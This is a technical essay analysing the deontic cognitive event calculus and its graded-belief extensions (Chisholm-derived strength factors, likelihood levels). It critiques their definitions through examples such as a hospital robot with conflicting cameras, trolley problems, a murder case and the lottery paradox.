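# Graded belief in the deontic cognitive event calculus: strength factors, likelihood levels and ethical reasoning under uncertainty

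## The deontic cognitive event calculus and its lack of degrees of belief

The deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC, is a formal logic in which a computer program can prove statements about what agents perceive, believe, know, intend and ought to do. Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute developed it, largely for machines that reason about ethics and can show the proof behind a decision. "Deontic" means "concerning duty", "cognitive" refers to the mental attitudes, and the event calculus is an older logic of change over time that DCEC includes. Researchers have used dialects of DCEC to formalise the false-belief task (a psychological test of whether a subject understands that someone else holds a mistaken belief), weakness of will, and the doctrine of double effect, a principle about when an act with both good and bad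 effects is permissible.

In the original DCEC, an agent either believes a statement or does not. Since 2017 the Rensselaer group has added grades of belief, first with five "strength factors" adapted from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, and later with a longer scale of "likelihood levels" in an extended calculus, the inductive deontic cognitive event calculus (IDCEC). How the ungraded calculus works and where it fails matter a good deal to whether such grades let a proof-based system reason ethically when its perception is poor or the effects of its actions are uncertain.

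### What the calculus can express

DCEC belongs to a family of logics that its developers call cognitive calculi. *Cognitive Calculi*, an explanatory page from their own laboratory, the RAIR Lab, describes such a calculus as a formal language with operators for mental attitudes, plus a set of inference schemata, which are rule patterns for deriving one formula from others. The meaning of "believes" is given entirely by these rules, which determine what can be derived from a statement of belief and what such a statement can be derived from. DCEC's developers reject the more usual approach of interpreting belief and knowledge through sets of possible worlds.

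Every term in the language has a type, or "sort", like a variable in a typed programming language. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) list the main sorts in *Strength Factors*. Agents may be human or nonhuman. Moments may be simple, such as t, or complex, such as the birthday of Jack's son. Events happen at moments. An action type is abstract, such as eating, and an action is an event in which an agent performs an action type, such as Jack eating. A fluent is a state of the world that can hold at one moment and not at another, such as rain.

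The event calculus connects events with fluents. Its vocabulary includes happens(e, t) for event e happening at time t, holds(f, t) for fluent f holding at time t, and initiates and terminates for events that make a fluent true or false. Under a typical axiom, a fluent still holds if an event initiated it and no event has terminated it since. If a runaway trolley is on a track and nobody interferes, a program can use such axioms to derive that the trolley is at position 23 at time 23.

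The event calculus is a theory of physical change, and beliefs cannot be treated as just another sort of fluent in it. RAIR Lab's *the deontic cognitive event calculus dcec* gives the reason. Ordinary first-order logic lets one swap any two names for the same thing, but that swap can make a true statement about someone's beliefs false. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) works through a murder case. A detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe is in fact the owner of the knife. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, one could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and prove that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts what was given. DCEC therefore has special operators that block this substitution.

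| Operator | Reading |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | agent a perceives at time t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | it is common knowledge at t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | in circumstance φ, a ought at t to bring about χ |

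The φ in these formulas can itself contain operators, so attitudes nest. *Strength Factors* has this example:

∃t < now: B(john, now, P(mary, t, holds(raining, t)))

The formula means that there is some time t before now such that John now believes that Mary perceived at t that it was raining at t. It describes only John's belief, so it leaves open whether it rained at t and whether Mary perceived anything.

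Unlike the other operators, the obligation operator has a slot for the circumstance in which the obligation applies. Simpler logics of obligation, which use only "it ought to be that χ", lead to well-known contradictions, and the extra slot is meant to block them. A prohibition is an obligation that some action not happen.

### From a percept to an intention

*Strength Factors* works with a cut-down version of DCEC that keeps only perception and belief, and it has two rules for them. Under the perception rule, what an agent perceives at one time it believes at any later time:

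from P(a, t₁, φ) and t₁ < t₂, derive B(a, t₂, φ)

Under the closure rule, an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs:

from B(a, t₁, φ₁), …, B(a, tₘ, φₘ), where φ₁, …, φₘ together prove φ and t is later than every tᵢ, derive B(a, t, φ)

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that no human believes all the consequences of their beliefs. They describe the rule as an idealisation that better fits deliberate agents such as organisations. The rule is plausible for a robot running a theorem prover, within the limits of computing time.

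In the full calculus, perceiving implies knowing, and knowing implies believing. Knowing also implies truth, so one may derive φ from K(a, t, φ). *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), which applies DCEC to modelling a room, relies on the same chain and adds in a note that knowledge cannot be inferred from belief. "Perceives" in full DCEC is therefore a success word, as "sees" often is in English, so a robot can perceive that a door is open only if the door is open.

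Duty enters through a schema that appears in several publications with small variations. The version in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, is this:

from B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), derive K(a, t, I(a, t, χ))

If an agent believes that it is in circumstance φ, believes that in φ it ought to bring about χ, and really does have that duty, then it knows that it intends χ. The duty has to be real as well as believed, but the agent only has to believe that it is in φ. An agent that is wrong about its circumstance will therefore form the intention just as firmly as one that is right.

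The double-effect paper applies this machinery to two familiar trolley problems in which no one has a false belief. In both, a trolley will kill two people unless the agent intervenes. In the first, the agent can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push a person into its path. Given a duty to save the two, the program derived the intention to save them by the schema above. It then checked four conditions: that the action is not forbidden, that the good outweighs the harm by more than a set amount, that the agent intends some good effect and no bad one, and that the harm is not the means to the good. Switching met all four conditions, but pushing failed the last. The proofs came from ShadowProver, the group's theorem prover, which alternates between an ordinary first-order prover and the rules for the mental operators. The simulations used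 39 and 38 formulas and each ran in about a second or less. The checks added about another second in all.

Nothing in the program's input is uncertain. The two people stand at positions 4 and 5 and cannot move in time, the switch works, the trolley kills whomever it hits, and each death counts as −1. The duty is also given as input, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend on the ground that experimenters tell human subjects outright whom to save. In their conclusion, they call the formalisation "devoid of any mechanisms for handling uncertainty" and announce work on probabilistic versions of the calculus.

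### What one bad reading does

Suppose a hospital robot, r, watches over a ward at night and has a duty to call a nurse if a patient is lying on the floor. At time 1, its vision software misidentifies a heap of blankets as the patient and passes the logic the percept P(r, 1, holds(onfloor(patient), 1)). By the perception rule, the robot believes at time 2 that the patient was on the floor. The belief doesn't record that the floor-level camera captured only a dim shape from a bad angle. It has the same standing as the robot's belief that two and two make four, and the duty schema turns it into an intention to call the nurse.

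That is a false alarm, and a ward can live with it. But say the robot also has a ceiling camera, which correctly shows the patient in bed. Now there are two percepts, and the robot has a background belief that nobody is on the floor and in bed at once. The derivation is short:

1. The robot believes that the patient was on the floor at time 1 (perception rule, floor camera).
2. It believes that the patient was in bed at time 1 (perception rule, ceiling camera).
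3. It believes that these cannot both be true.
4. It believes ψ, for any statement ψ whatever (closure rule).

The last step uses the standard fact that in classical logic any statement ψ can be derived from a contradiction. From A we can derive "A or ψ", and from "A or ψ" and "not A" we can derive ψ. The robot's beliefs now include a contradiction, and it believes everything that can be derived from its beliefs, so it believes every statement.

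The contradiction created when two cameras disagree about a heap of blankets also affects decisions unrelated to the patient. Suppose the robot has a standing duty to unlock the exits if there is a fire, and another to keep them locked if there is none. Because of the contradiction, it now believes both that there is a fire and that there is no fire. Since both duties hold and the robot believes that they do, it intends both to unlock the exits and to keep them locked.

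The problem is worse in the full calculus, where perceiving something implies knowing it, and knowing it implies that it is true. Both readings therefore become facts of the theory in which the program reasons, and the contradiction is no longer confined to the robot's beliefs. The prover could then prove any formula, including, for every possible action, that the robot ought not to perform it. A test like the first condition of the double-effect check, which an action passes only if the prover cannot prove it forbidden, would reject every action.

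The robot also cannot revise beliefs it formed from perception. The event calculus lets a program drop some conclusions when it is given a new event, but neither the perception rule nor the closure rule lets the robot retract a percept. A third, sharper image of the blankets would therefore add a belief without removing any earlier ones.

A filter could avoid the contradiction by resolving the conflict before it reaches the logic. It would combine the two cameras' output, select "in bed" as the better reading, and pass on only that percept. Many robots work roughly this way, but the uncertainty is then missing from the proof. The argument that the robot later shows to a nurse or an investigator looks just as solid whether the filter's confidence was 51 or 99.9 per cent. This matters because the main reason for using a logic like DCEC is to be able to show a sound argument for each decision.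 The filter also handles only conflicts between sensors, and a robot can be uncertain about other things.

### Three sources of uncertainty

The ward example shows uncertainty that comes from perception. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, a later paper from the group, opens with a similar example involving humans. Alice sees a blue cube on a table, but Bob, who is beside her and looking through his glasses, says it is an orange sphere. Deductive logic can show that they disagree, but it can't determine whom to believe. The paper also notes that both people and robots perceive in messy surroundings, where even the lighting can make a percept doubtful.

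Bob's remark is also a report, and the calculus handles reports differently from percepts. When one agent tells another that φ, the hearer comes to believe that the speaker believes φ, but does not come to believe φ itself. Two agents who contradict each other therefore cause no explosion, because it is consistent for one to believe the patient is in bed and the other to believe she is on the floor. But the hearer learns nothing about the patient. A designer who wants it to learn something has to add a rule of trust. Without degrees of belief, that rule must have the hearer either believe the speaker fully, which risks the contradiction again, or not at all. The schema also assumes that speakers are sincere, which is a strong assumption. The problem gets harder in the setting of *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu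 and Giancola, 2021), where an agent has to solve an ethical problem from what several others tell it, and those others may themselves be passing on what they heard.

DCEC greatly simplifies the outcomes of actions, which an agent may be unable to predict even if it perceives perfectly. Under one schema, if an agent intends something now, it later perceives it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that this leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions, and *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018) includes the same caveat beside the schema. Combined with the other schemata, this one implies that an agent with a real duty, who believes it is in the circumstance where that duty applies, intends the required act, later perceives it, and therefore knows it, which makes it true. In this logic, a robot that ought to save someone, and believes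 that it is in the situation where the duty applies, will save them.

The double-effect paper remarks that most rational people would love to win a million dollars but do not intend to, because they think it is out of reach. It concludes that intention depends partly on the perceived chance of success, which the duty schema does not represent.

Other people's behaviour adds to the doubt about outcomes. *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (Giancola, 2023), the dissertation that introduced IDCEC, describes a driver whose light has just turned green and who sees a car on the left speeding up towards a red light. The driver sensibly waits, despite having the right of way, because she thinks it highly likely that the other car will run the light. She doesn't need to calculate how often recorded cars have run red lights. Giancola takes this as a reason to give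 machines qualitative grades of belief instead of probabilities. The example is a fair description of how people drive, but it is less clearly a reason to build a machine that way, since a machine might have the frequencies.

A graded calculus would have to let the ward robot believe "on the floor" and "in bed" with different strengths, without believing everything, and then decide sensibly what to do about the nurse. Four questions arise for each proposed calculus and each case to which it is applied.

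- Where do the grades come from? Somebody or something has to decide that the ceiling camera deserves more belief than the floor camera. If the designer types in the answer, the logic has only moved the problem.
- How do they pass through a proof? A conclusion may rest on a strong premise and a weak one, or on a long row of fairly strong ones, and the rules have to fix how strongly the agent should believe it.
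- How do they reach a duty or an action? The schema from duty to intention has a plain "believes" in it, and a graded system needs to settle how much belief is enough. Calling a nurse needlessly and failing to call one are mistakes of very different sizes, so the same threshold may not suit both.
- What did anyone actually run or measure? The trolley timings, for instance, establish that a prover can find certain proofs in about a second from inputs that the authors wrote by hand, which is a real result about provers and tells one nothing about whether a robot's beliefs would be right.

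## Five strengths of belief derived from Chisholm's epistemology

*Strength Factors* presents Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first graded system, S, which adds five graded belief operators to DCEC's plain B. B¹(a, t, φ) means that agent a finds φ acceptable at time t, B⁵(a, t, φ) means that a is certain of φ, and the other three grades lie between these. All five are defined using one comparison between attitudes, which Chisholm called being "more reasonable", so in principle they do not depend on the designer's preferences.

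The grades are words instead of percentages because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want machines to explain their doubts to ordinary people, who often misread probabilities. They cite a 1991 article by D. H. Kaye and Jonathan Koehler on whether jurors can understand probabilistic evidence. A machine that had acted on φ could first tell the user that believing φ was more reasonable than believing the opposite, and then explain why. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that they have not worked these explanations out. They also did not test whether people understand "some presumption in favour" any better than "70 per cent".

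Verbal grades of this kind have a precedent in Backman's *Epistemically-Qualified Judgment* (1992), which described a formal system for judgments that open with phrases like "it is almost certain that" or "it is plausible that", without assigning numbers to the phrases. S, by contrast, uses probabilities wherever they are available.

### What "more reasonable" compares

Chisholm's relation compares the attitudes a person can take toward a statement. The person can believe it, deny it (believe its negation) or withhold judgment, and one of these may be more reasonable for that person than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*, being more reasonable was the only epistemic notion he left undefined, and he used it to define all the others, such as being certain or being evident.

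Chisholm explained informally that everyone has a duty to try to believe what is true and avoid believing what is false, and that the more reasonable attitude is the one that better fulfills this duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* gives the example of a small furry animal with a tail, seen too far off to identify. Believing that it is a dog is more reasonable than denying it, but withholding judgment is more reasonable than either.

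In S, the symbol ≻ stands for "is more reasonable than", relative to an agent and a time. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require two things of it, both already in Chisholm:

- Asymmetry: if one attitude is more reasonable than another, the second is not more reasonable than the first. It follows that no attitude is more reasonable than itself.
- Transitivity: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.

Withholding φ is the formula ¬B(a, t, φ) ∧ ¬B(a, t, ¬φ), so an agent that withholds φ also withholds its negation. *Strength Factors* mistakenly calls Chisholm's system agent-free. An excerpt from Alvin Plantinga in the Gifford Archives gives the system's undefined relation as "p is more reasonable than q for S at t", where S is a person. The attempt to compute this relation is new in *Strength Factors*, since Chisholm never tried to do so.

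### The five levels and their order

The definitions are short.

| Strength | Name | Condition on φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | acceptable | withholding φ is not more reasonable than believing φ |
| 2 | some presumption in favour | believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ |
| 3 | beyond reasonable doubt | believing φ is more reasonable than withholding φ |
| 4 | evident | φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and any statement more reasonable to believe than φ is certain |
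| 5 | certain | φ is beyond reasonable doubt, and no statement is more reasonable to believe than φ |

These definitions come from the second edition of Chisholm's *Theory of Knowledge* (1977), although *Strength Factors* cites the third. Chisholm changed them between editions. In the first (1966), a statement was "evident" if it was more reasonable to believe than to withhold and nothing was more reasonable to believe than it. He later required this of a "certain" statement. He meant the weaker "evident" of 1977 to mark the level that knowledge requires, because he held that we know many things without being certain of them. By the third edition (1989), he had thirteen steps: six positive, six negative and a zero that he called "counterbalanced".

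The 2017 system departs from Chisholm at the bottom of the scale, where he ranked "acceptable" above "some presumption in favour". One of his examples is the statement that the Pope will be in Rome on 5 October five years from now. The Pope is in Rome on most days, so believing this is more reasonable than denying it, and there is some presumption in its favour. But withholding judgment is more reasonable still, so the statement isn't acceptable. For a statement that is acceptable but not beyond reasonable doubt, Chisholm imagined seeming to see something red under questionable lighting. Believing that the thing is red may then be exactly as reasonable as withholding judgment. He also held that if withholding is not more reasonable than believing, then believing is more reasonable than disbelieving, which means that whatever is acceptable has a presumption in its favour.

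Govindarajulu and Bringsjord number the two levels in the opposite order and state a theorem that belief at any strength implies belief at every lower strength. On their numbering, the proposition that the Pope is in Rome has strength 2 but not strength 1, so the example is inconsistent with the theorem.

Strength 5 implies strength 4 because, if nothing is more reasonable to believe than φ, it is trivially true that everything more reasonable is certain. Strength 4 includes strength 3 by definition. The lower steps of the theorem need more than asymmetry and transitivity, because the ordering in the Pope example (withholding first, believing second, denying last) satisfies both. S also has a consistency condition, that an agent believes φ at a given strength if and only if it does not believe ¬φ at that strength. The lower steps can be proved with this condition.

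1. Suppose φ is beyond reasonable doubt, so that believing φ ≻ withholding. By asymmetry withholding is not more reasonable than believing φ, which makes φ acceptable.
2. By the consistency condition ¬φ is then not acceptable, which means that withholding ≻ believing ¬φ. Transitivity gives believing φ ≻ believing ¬φ, so strength 3 implies strength 2.
3. Now suppose only that believing φ ≻ believing ¬φ, and that φ is not acceptable. Then withholding ≻ believing φ, and by transitivity withholding ≻ believing ¬φ as well. Neither φ nor ¬φ is acceptable, which the consistency condition forbids. So φ is acceptable after all, and strength 2 implies strength 1.

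The condition is very demanding because it is an "if and only if". One direction is harmless, since an agent that believes φ at some strength should not also believe ¬φ at that strength. The other direction requires an agent that does not believe ¬φ at a given strength to believe φ at that strength. The agent must therefore be certain of every statement or of its negation. For example, it must be certain that the number of stars in the galaxy is even or certain that it is not.

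Combined with the theorem, this reduces the five levels to one. Suppose an agent finds φ acceptable but is not certain of it. The condition at strength 5 then implies that it is certain of ¬φ, and the theorem implies that it also finds ¬φ acceptable. But the condition at strength 1 does not allow it to find both acceptable. So the agent is certain of whatever it finds acceptable.

This result is plainly unintended, and a simple repair is to put "acceptable" back above "some presumption in favour", keep only the harmless direction of the consistency condition, and add Chisholm's principle that whatever is acceptable has a presumption in its favour. "Beyond reasonable doubt" then implies "acceptable" by asymmetry, "acceptable" implies "some presumption" by the principle, and the agent need not have a view about the stars.

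The formula for "evident" has a smaller fault. Chisholm's definition requires every statement that is more reasonable to believe than φ to be certain. The formula in *Strength Factors* instead says "there is a ψ such that if believing ψ is more reasonable than believing φ, then ψ is certain". Choosing φ itself as ψ always satisfies this, because believing φ is never more reasonable than believing φ, so the "if" part is false and the conditional is true. Read literally, the formula therefore makes every statement that is beyond reasonable doubt evident, and levels 3 and 4 are the same. Changing "there is" to "for every" fixes this.

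The names could also mislead the lay people for whom Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose them. Their main illustration of "beyond reasonable doubt" is a murder, and in English common law the phrase means roughly that the evidence leaves no other reasonable explanation. Chisholm used it for any statement that is more reasonable to believe than to withhold. His example was that the President is in Washington today, given that one saw him there yesterday and he spends most of his time there. Few juries would convict on evidence of that kind.

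### Computing the comparison

S has three clauses for deciding which of two statements is more reasonable to believe, and an agent tries them in order. Γ (gamma) stands for the agent's background knowledge.

- **Probability.** If both statements have probabilities, the more probable one is more reasonable to believe.
- **Proof cost.** Otherwise, if the agent can prove both from Γ, the one with the cheaper proof is more reasonable.
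- **Change.** Otherwise, the agent works out how much it would have to alter Γ, by adding or removing statements, before it could prove each one. The statement that needs the smaller alteration is more reasonable.

The murder example uses the change clause. A detective, s, is investigating a murder at time t₃. He or she is certain that either Alice or Bob is the murderer, that the murder involved a particular gun, that whoever owned the gun at t₃ committed the murder, and that Alice owned it at the earlier time t₀. These facts do not establish who the murderer is, because the gun may have changed owners between t₀ and t₃.

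To prove that Alice did it, the detective only has to assume that her ownership did not change between t₀ and t₃. To prove that she didn't, the detective has to assume that something happened to transfer ownership to Bob, for example that she sold him the gun. The second assumption is more complex, so believing that Alice is the murderer is more reasonable than believing that she is not. There is therefore some presumption in favour of her guilt, which is strength 2.

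Now suppose the detective becomes certain that Alice's ownership never changed. Γ then proves, without alteration, that the detective believes Alice is the murderer. Withholding judgment would mean believing neither that she did it nor that she didn't, and Γ does not prove the absence of either belief. The detective would have to alter Γ to withhold judgment, so believing is more reasonable than withholding, and Alice's guilt is beyond reasonable doubt.

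This reasoning is sensible, and it needs no figures for how often guns change hands. But the first half depends on an assumption, stated in passing, that the two additions considered are the only ones allowed. Otherwise the detective could add "Bob owned the gun at t₃", which is as long as "Alice owned the gun at t₃", and the presumption would vanish. The detective could even add "Alice is not the murderer". For the clause to give useful answers, someone has to decide beforehand which additions count as explanations, and that decision largely determines the result in this example.

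The proof-cost clause is harder to defend. If an agent can prove two statements from premises it is certain of, the length of each proof has little to do with the evidence for them. The rule makes some sense for people, who have more chances to make a mistake in a long proof, but that reason doesn't apply to a theorem prover that checks every step.

The probability clause has a different problem. Probabilities belong to plain statements such as "it is raining", while the levels compare attitudes. One can assign the probability of φ to the attitude of believing φ. Comparing belief in φ with belief in ¬φ then means checking whether the probability of φ is above one half, which settles level 2. But this does not work for the other levels, because levels 1 and 3 compare believing with withholding, which has no probability, and levels 4 and 5 include level 3.

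If the belief operators are deleted, as they are for convenience in the murder example, withholding φ becomes "not φ, and not not φ", a contradiction with probability 0. Any statement with a probability above 0 would then be beyond reasonable doubt, including a one-in-a-million accident. If withholding is instead given no probability, a statement that is 51 per cent likely and one that is 99.9 per cent likely both count as presumptions, and their probabilities cannot raise either to a higher level.

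The three clauses can also break transitivity, which S requires. Suppose an agent can prove none of the statements p, q and r, and that p has probability 0.6, q has probability 0.4, and r has no assigned probability. Suppose also that the agent would have to add one assumption to prove q, two to prove r and three to prove p. The probability clause makes p more reasonable than q. Because r has no probability, the change clause applies to the other two comparisons, and it makes q more reasonable than r and r more reasonable than p, which completes a circle. A designer could avoid this by choosing a measure of change that always agrees with the probabilities, but then the agent would need probabilities for nearly every statement, and S is partly meant to work without them.

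### Grading statements known to be false

The change clause is also used to compare counterfactuals, which here are statements the agent is sure are false, such as that it rained yesterday when it did not. A machine may need to compare such statements when it explains why it acted as it did and what else might have happened. Both statements have probability 0, so the agent has to set the probability clause aside. For each statement, it looks for the consistent set of beliefs closest to its own that would prove the statement. The statement with the closer set is more reasonable.

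Later in 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took another approach and defined a counterfactual conditional. Under their definition, "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true" follows from Γ when some part of Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. Any such part is enough, however much of Γ it leaves out. They used this definition to formalise a condition that their earlier trolley program lacked, that an agent forced to do harm would rather be in a different situation. They left combining it with the uncertainty system to future work.

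The combination would be useful because the ungraded definition is too permissive and accepts proofs of conflicting counterfactuals. Suppose an agent believes four things: the door stayed shut, the alarm was armed, opening the door while the alarm is armed sets it off, and the alarm did not sound. From the second and third beliefs, the agent can prove that the alarm would have sounded if the door had opened. From the fourth belief alone, it can also prove that the alarm would *not* have sounded.

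A measure of closeness ought to favour the first, but a simple count of changes ranks the two equally. To reach a set in which the door opened and the alarm sounded, the agent drops two beliefs (that the door stayed shut and that the alarm was silent) and adds one. To reach a set in which the door opened and the alarm stayed silent, it also drops two (that the door stayed shut, and either that the alarm was armed or that opening the door sets it off) and adds one. S can break the tie only by giving some beliefs more weight than others, and *Strength Factors* contains no weights.

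### Carrying strengths through a proof

S has graded versions of the two rules for perception and belief. The perception rule now gives the resulting belief the highest strength:

from P(a, t₁, φ) and t₁ < t₂, derive B⁵(a, t₂, φ)

The closure rule takes premises believed at strengths s₁, …, sₘ:

from Bˢ¹(a, t₁, φ₁), …, Bˢᵐ(a, tₘ, φₘ), where φ₁, …, φₘ together prove φ, t is later than every tᵢ, and no two strengths differ by more than u, derive Bˢ(a, t, φ), where s is the smallest of s₁, …, sₘ

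The conclusion is therefore only as strong as the weakest premise. If a detective is certain that the murderer left by the back door, and it is beyond reasonable doubt that Alice is the murderer, then it is beyond reasonable doubt that Alice left by the back door. The number of premises does not affect the strength of the conclusion, so doubt does not build up over a long proof. The later calculus shares this feature.

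The gap limit, u, is 2 by default, so an agent may combine a premise of strength 5 with one of strength 3, but not with one of strength 2. While the detective only presumes that Alice is the murderer, the detective cannot combine that presumption with the certainty about the back door, and so cannot even presume that she left that way. Most everyday reasoning applies well-established general knowledge to uncertain particulars, which is the kind of inference the limit blocks.

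The theorem about levels provides a way around the limit, which would otherwise block this inference. Belief at strength 5 implies belief at strength 2. The detective can therefore restate the certainty about the back door as a belief of strength 2, combine it with the presumption about Alice, and conclude with strength 2 that she left by the back door. The two premises now have the same strength, so the limit does not apply. The same method works for any premises, and the agent always reaches the conclusion it would have reached without the limit. The limit would have an effect only if the rule used just the highest strength at which the agent holds each premise. This matters for the lottery paradox because the proposed solution relies on the limit.

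The closure rule also conflicts with the definitions about Alice's guilt. Once her continued ownership of the gun is certain, every premise in the case against her has strength 5, so by the weakest-link rule her guilt does too. The paper claims only strength 3 for it. That is compatible with the rule, since strength 5 implies strength 3, and the derivation may simply have stopped early. Under the proof-cost clause, however, each premise is more reasonable to believe than her guilt, because the detective can prove any single premise in one step but needs several to prove her guilt. Her guilt is therefore not certain by the definition of "certain", which contradicts the rule.

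### Perception without doubt

Every percept has strength 5, so S cannot represent a poor view. When the ward robot's two cameras disagree, the robot becomes certain both that the patient was on the floor and that she was not. This violates even the harmless half of the consistency condition, and the grades do not help resolve the conflict.

A designer could bypass the perception rule and enter the floor camera's report directly as a belief of strength 1 or 2. The robot would then believe weakly that the patient was on the floor and strongly that she was not, which is the desired result. But the designer would have chosen the strength by hand instead of deriving it from the three clauses.

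Chisholm's own theory was more careful about perception. His example of a merely acceptable belief is a doubtful percept, a thing that looks red under questionable lighting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his principles, from the 1966 edition, for assigning levels to beliefs from the senses and from memory. If someone believes that they perceive a thing to have some property, it is "reasonable" for them to believe that it has that property, a level he later renamed "beyond reasonable doubt". For properties that the senses detect directly, such as colour, the belief can be evident, though wider circumstances can override this. The encyclopedia's example is a person who has knowingly taken a hallucinogenic drug and seems to see a unicorn. Beliefs based on memory start lower, and many are only acceptable.

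Chisholm also let beliefs strengthen each other. If several acceptable statements are logically independent and each is confirmed by all the rest, every one of them rises to the level of "reasonable". A person who seems to see a doorknob, feel it and remember it has better grounds for believing it is there than any one of those experiences would give. S has no equivalent. Its weakest-link rule can only keep a strength the same or lower it, so a second camera that agrees with the first does not strengthen the belief. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord adopted Chisholm's scale without his principles for placing beliefs on it, which a robot with poor sensors needs at least as much as the scale itself.

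### What the authors left unspecified

*Strength Factors* describes S as work in progress. It does not specify the four functions behind the three clauses, Pr, ρ, π and δ, and it lists defining and testing candidates for them among the easier remaining tasks. Finding the smallest change to Γ in a reasonable time is among the harder ones. The second of the two versions posted online, which thanks three anonymous referees, adds to the list of future work a comparison with other systems for handling uncertainty, but still does not specify the four functions.

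They only sketch the program that would do the reasoning. It would turn a nested belief, such as a's belief that b believes Q, into an ordinary first-order formula in which Q carries a label recording who believes what and when. A standard first-order prover could then do the remaining reasoning. They mention that negations, equalities and the strengths complicate the translation, but don't explain how to handle these. They have an exact method but expect an approximate one, which discards some beliefs when Γ is large, to be more useful.

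For the murder, they built two ordinary proofs in Slate, their laboratory's software for constructing arguments. One shows that Alice is the murderer and the other that she is not, and neither uses the belief operators. They did not use a program to compare the complexity of the two sets of assumptions, and they regard the result as easy to see. It is easy to see in this example if one accepts their restriction on what the detective may add.

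Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program for proving counterfactual conditionals gives some idea of how much computation the change clause might need. The program searches through subsets of Γ, and in the worst case it has to try all of them, which is 32,768 for 15 premises. They ran it on 16 small problems with between 2 and 15 premises. Proving a true counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average and 11 seconds at most, while proving an ordinary "if … then" statement from the same premises took 0.17 seconds on average. Because no program can decide in general whether a set of first-order formulas is consistent, theirs looked for a contradiction until a time limit and assumed consistency if it found none. The change clause would need a similar search and would also have to find the *smallest* change, so a robot with thousands of beliefs could not run it in this form.

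*Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) changes the labels. Strength 1 becomes "more likely than not", strength 2 "likely" and strength 4 "overwhelmingly likely", while 3 and 5 remain "beyond reasonable doubt" and "certain". The paper also adds a zero, "counterbalanced", and five negative values that mirror the positive ones. It drops "acceptable", which removes the dispute about whether that label belongs above or below a presumption. But it doesn't say how "more reasonable" would define the new labels.

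Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also apply the grades to a problem about knowledge that Edmund Gettier described in 1963. A man, Smith, has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. Chisholm required that a known statement be evident. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu let knowledge come in the same grades as belief, so Smith has weak knowledge.

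It is unclear how weak Smith's knowledge is. In the main text they put it at strength 1, because the argument behind his belief supports no more than that. In a reply to an objection later in the paper, they put it at strength 2 but omit their reasons for lack of space. The objector had also asked why there should be five levels. They respond by listing the eleven values of the new scale, but give no reason for having either five or eleven.

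## The lottery paradox as a test of the five strengths

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first test of S is a puzzle that the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. A fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. Ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so it seems rational to believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. Anyone who combines these beliefs believes that every ticket will lose, but also knows that one will win.

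Kelp (2017), in *Lotteries and justification*, lists three principles that cannot all be true:

- One may justifiably believe whatever is highly probable.
- If one may justifiably believe each of two statements, one may justifiably believe both together.
- One may not justifiably believe a known contradiction.

DCEC's closure rule includes the principle that an agent who believes two statements also believes their conjunction. A theorem prover can't easily do without this principle, because most of what it does is combine premises.

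### Four strands for a trillion tickets

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a lottery with 10¹² tickets, t₁, t₂ and so on, and a rational agent, a, who has a complete and accurate description of it, Γ_L. They set out four strands of reasoning. The first two produce the paradox without graded belief, and the other two repeat the reasoning in S.

1. Γ_L proves that t₁ will win, or t₂ will win, and so on through all the tickets. The agent believes Γ_L, so it believes that some ticket will win.
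2. Γ_L also proves that each ticket has a 10⁻¹² chance of winning. That is less than the chance that a door will fall off a cruising 747 and flatten you when you next step outside, and you rationally believe that this won't happen. So the agent may believe of each ticket that it will lose. By the closure rule, it believes that they will all lose and, using Γ_L again, that no ticket will win.
3. In S, the agent is certain of Γ_L. By the graded closure rule, it believes at strength 5 that some ticket will win.
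4. Each ticket is more likely to lose than to win. The probability clause therefore makes it more reasonable to believe that the ticket will lose, which is strength 2. By reasoning "similar to that in Strand 2", the agent believes at strength 2 that no ticket will win.

The agent still has two contradictory beliefs, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that the contradiction is harmless. The beliefs have strengths 5 and 2, and this difference of 3 exceeds the default gap limit of 2. The closure rule therefore can't take both beliefs as premises, so the agent can't use them to derive arbitrary statements.

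They also note that the ungraded calculus has no rule for getting from "t₁ will almost certainly lose" to a belief that t₁ will lose, which is why strand 2 needs the falling door. DCEC alone therefore does not produce the paradox, but S does because its probability clause supplies the missing rule.

### Checking the solution against the rules of S

Strand 4 breaks the gap limit before it reaches its conclusion. The agent may combine its trillion beliefs about individual tickets into one list (t₁ will lose, t₂ will lose, and so on), since they all have strength 2. To conclude that no ticket will win, it also needs the premise that the list includes every ticket. That premise comes from Γ_L and has strength 5, so the agent can't combine it with the list under the gap limit.

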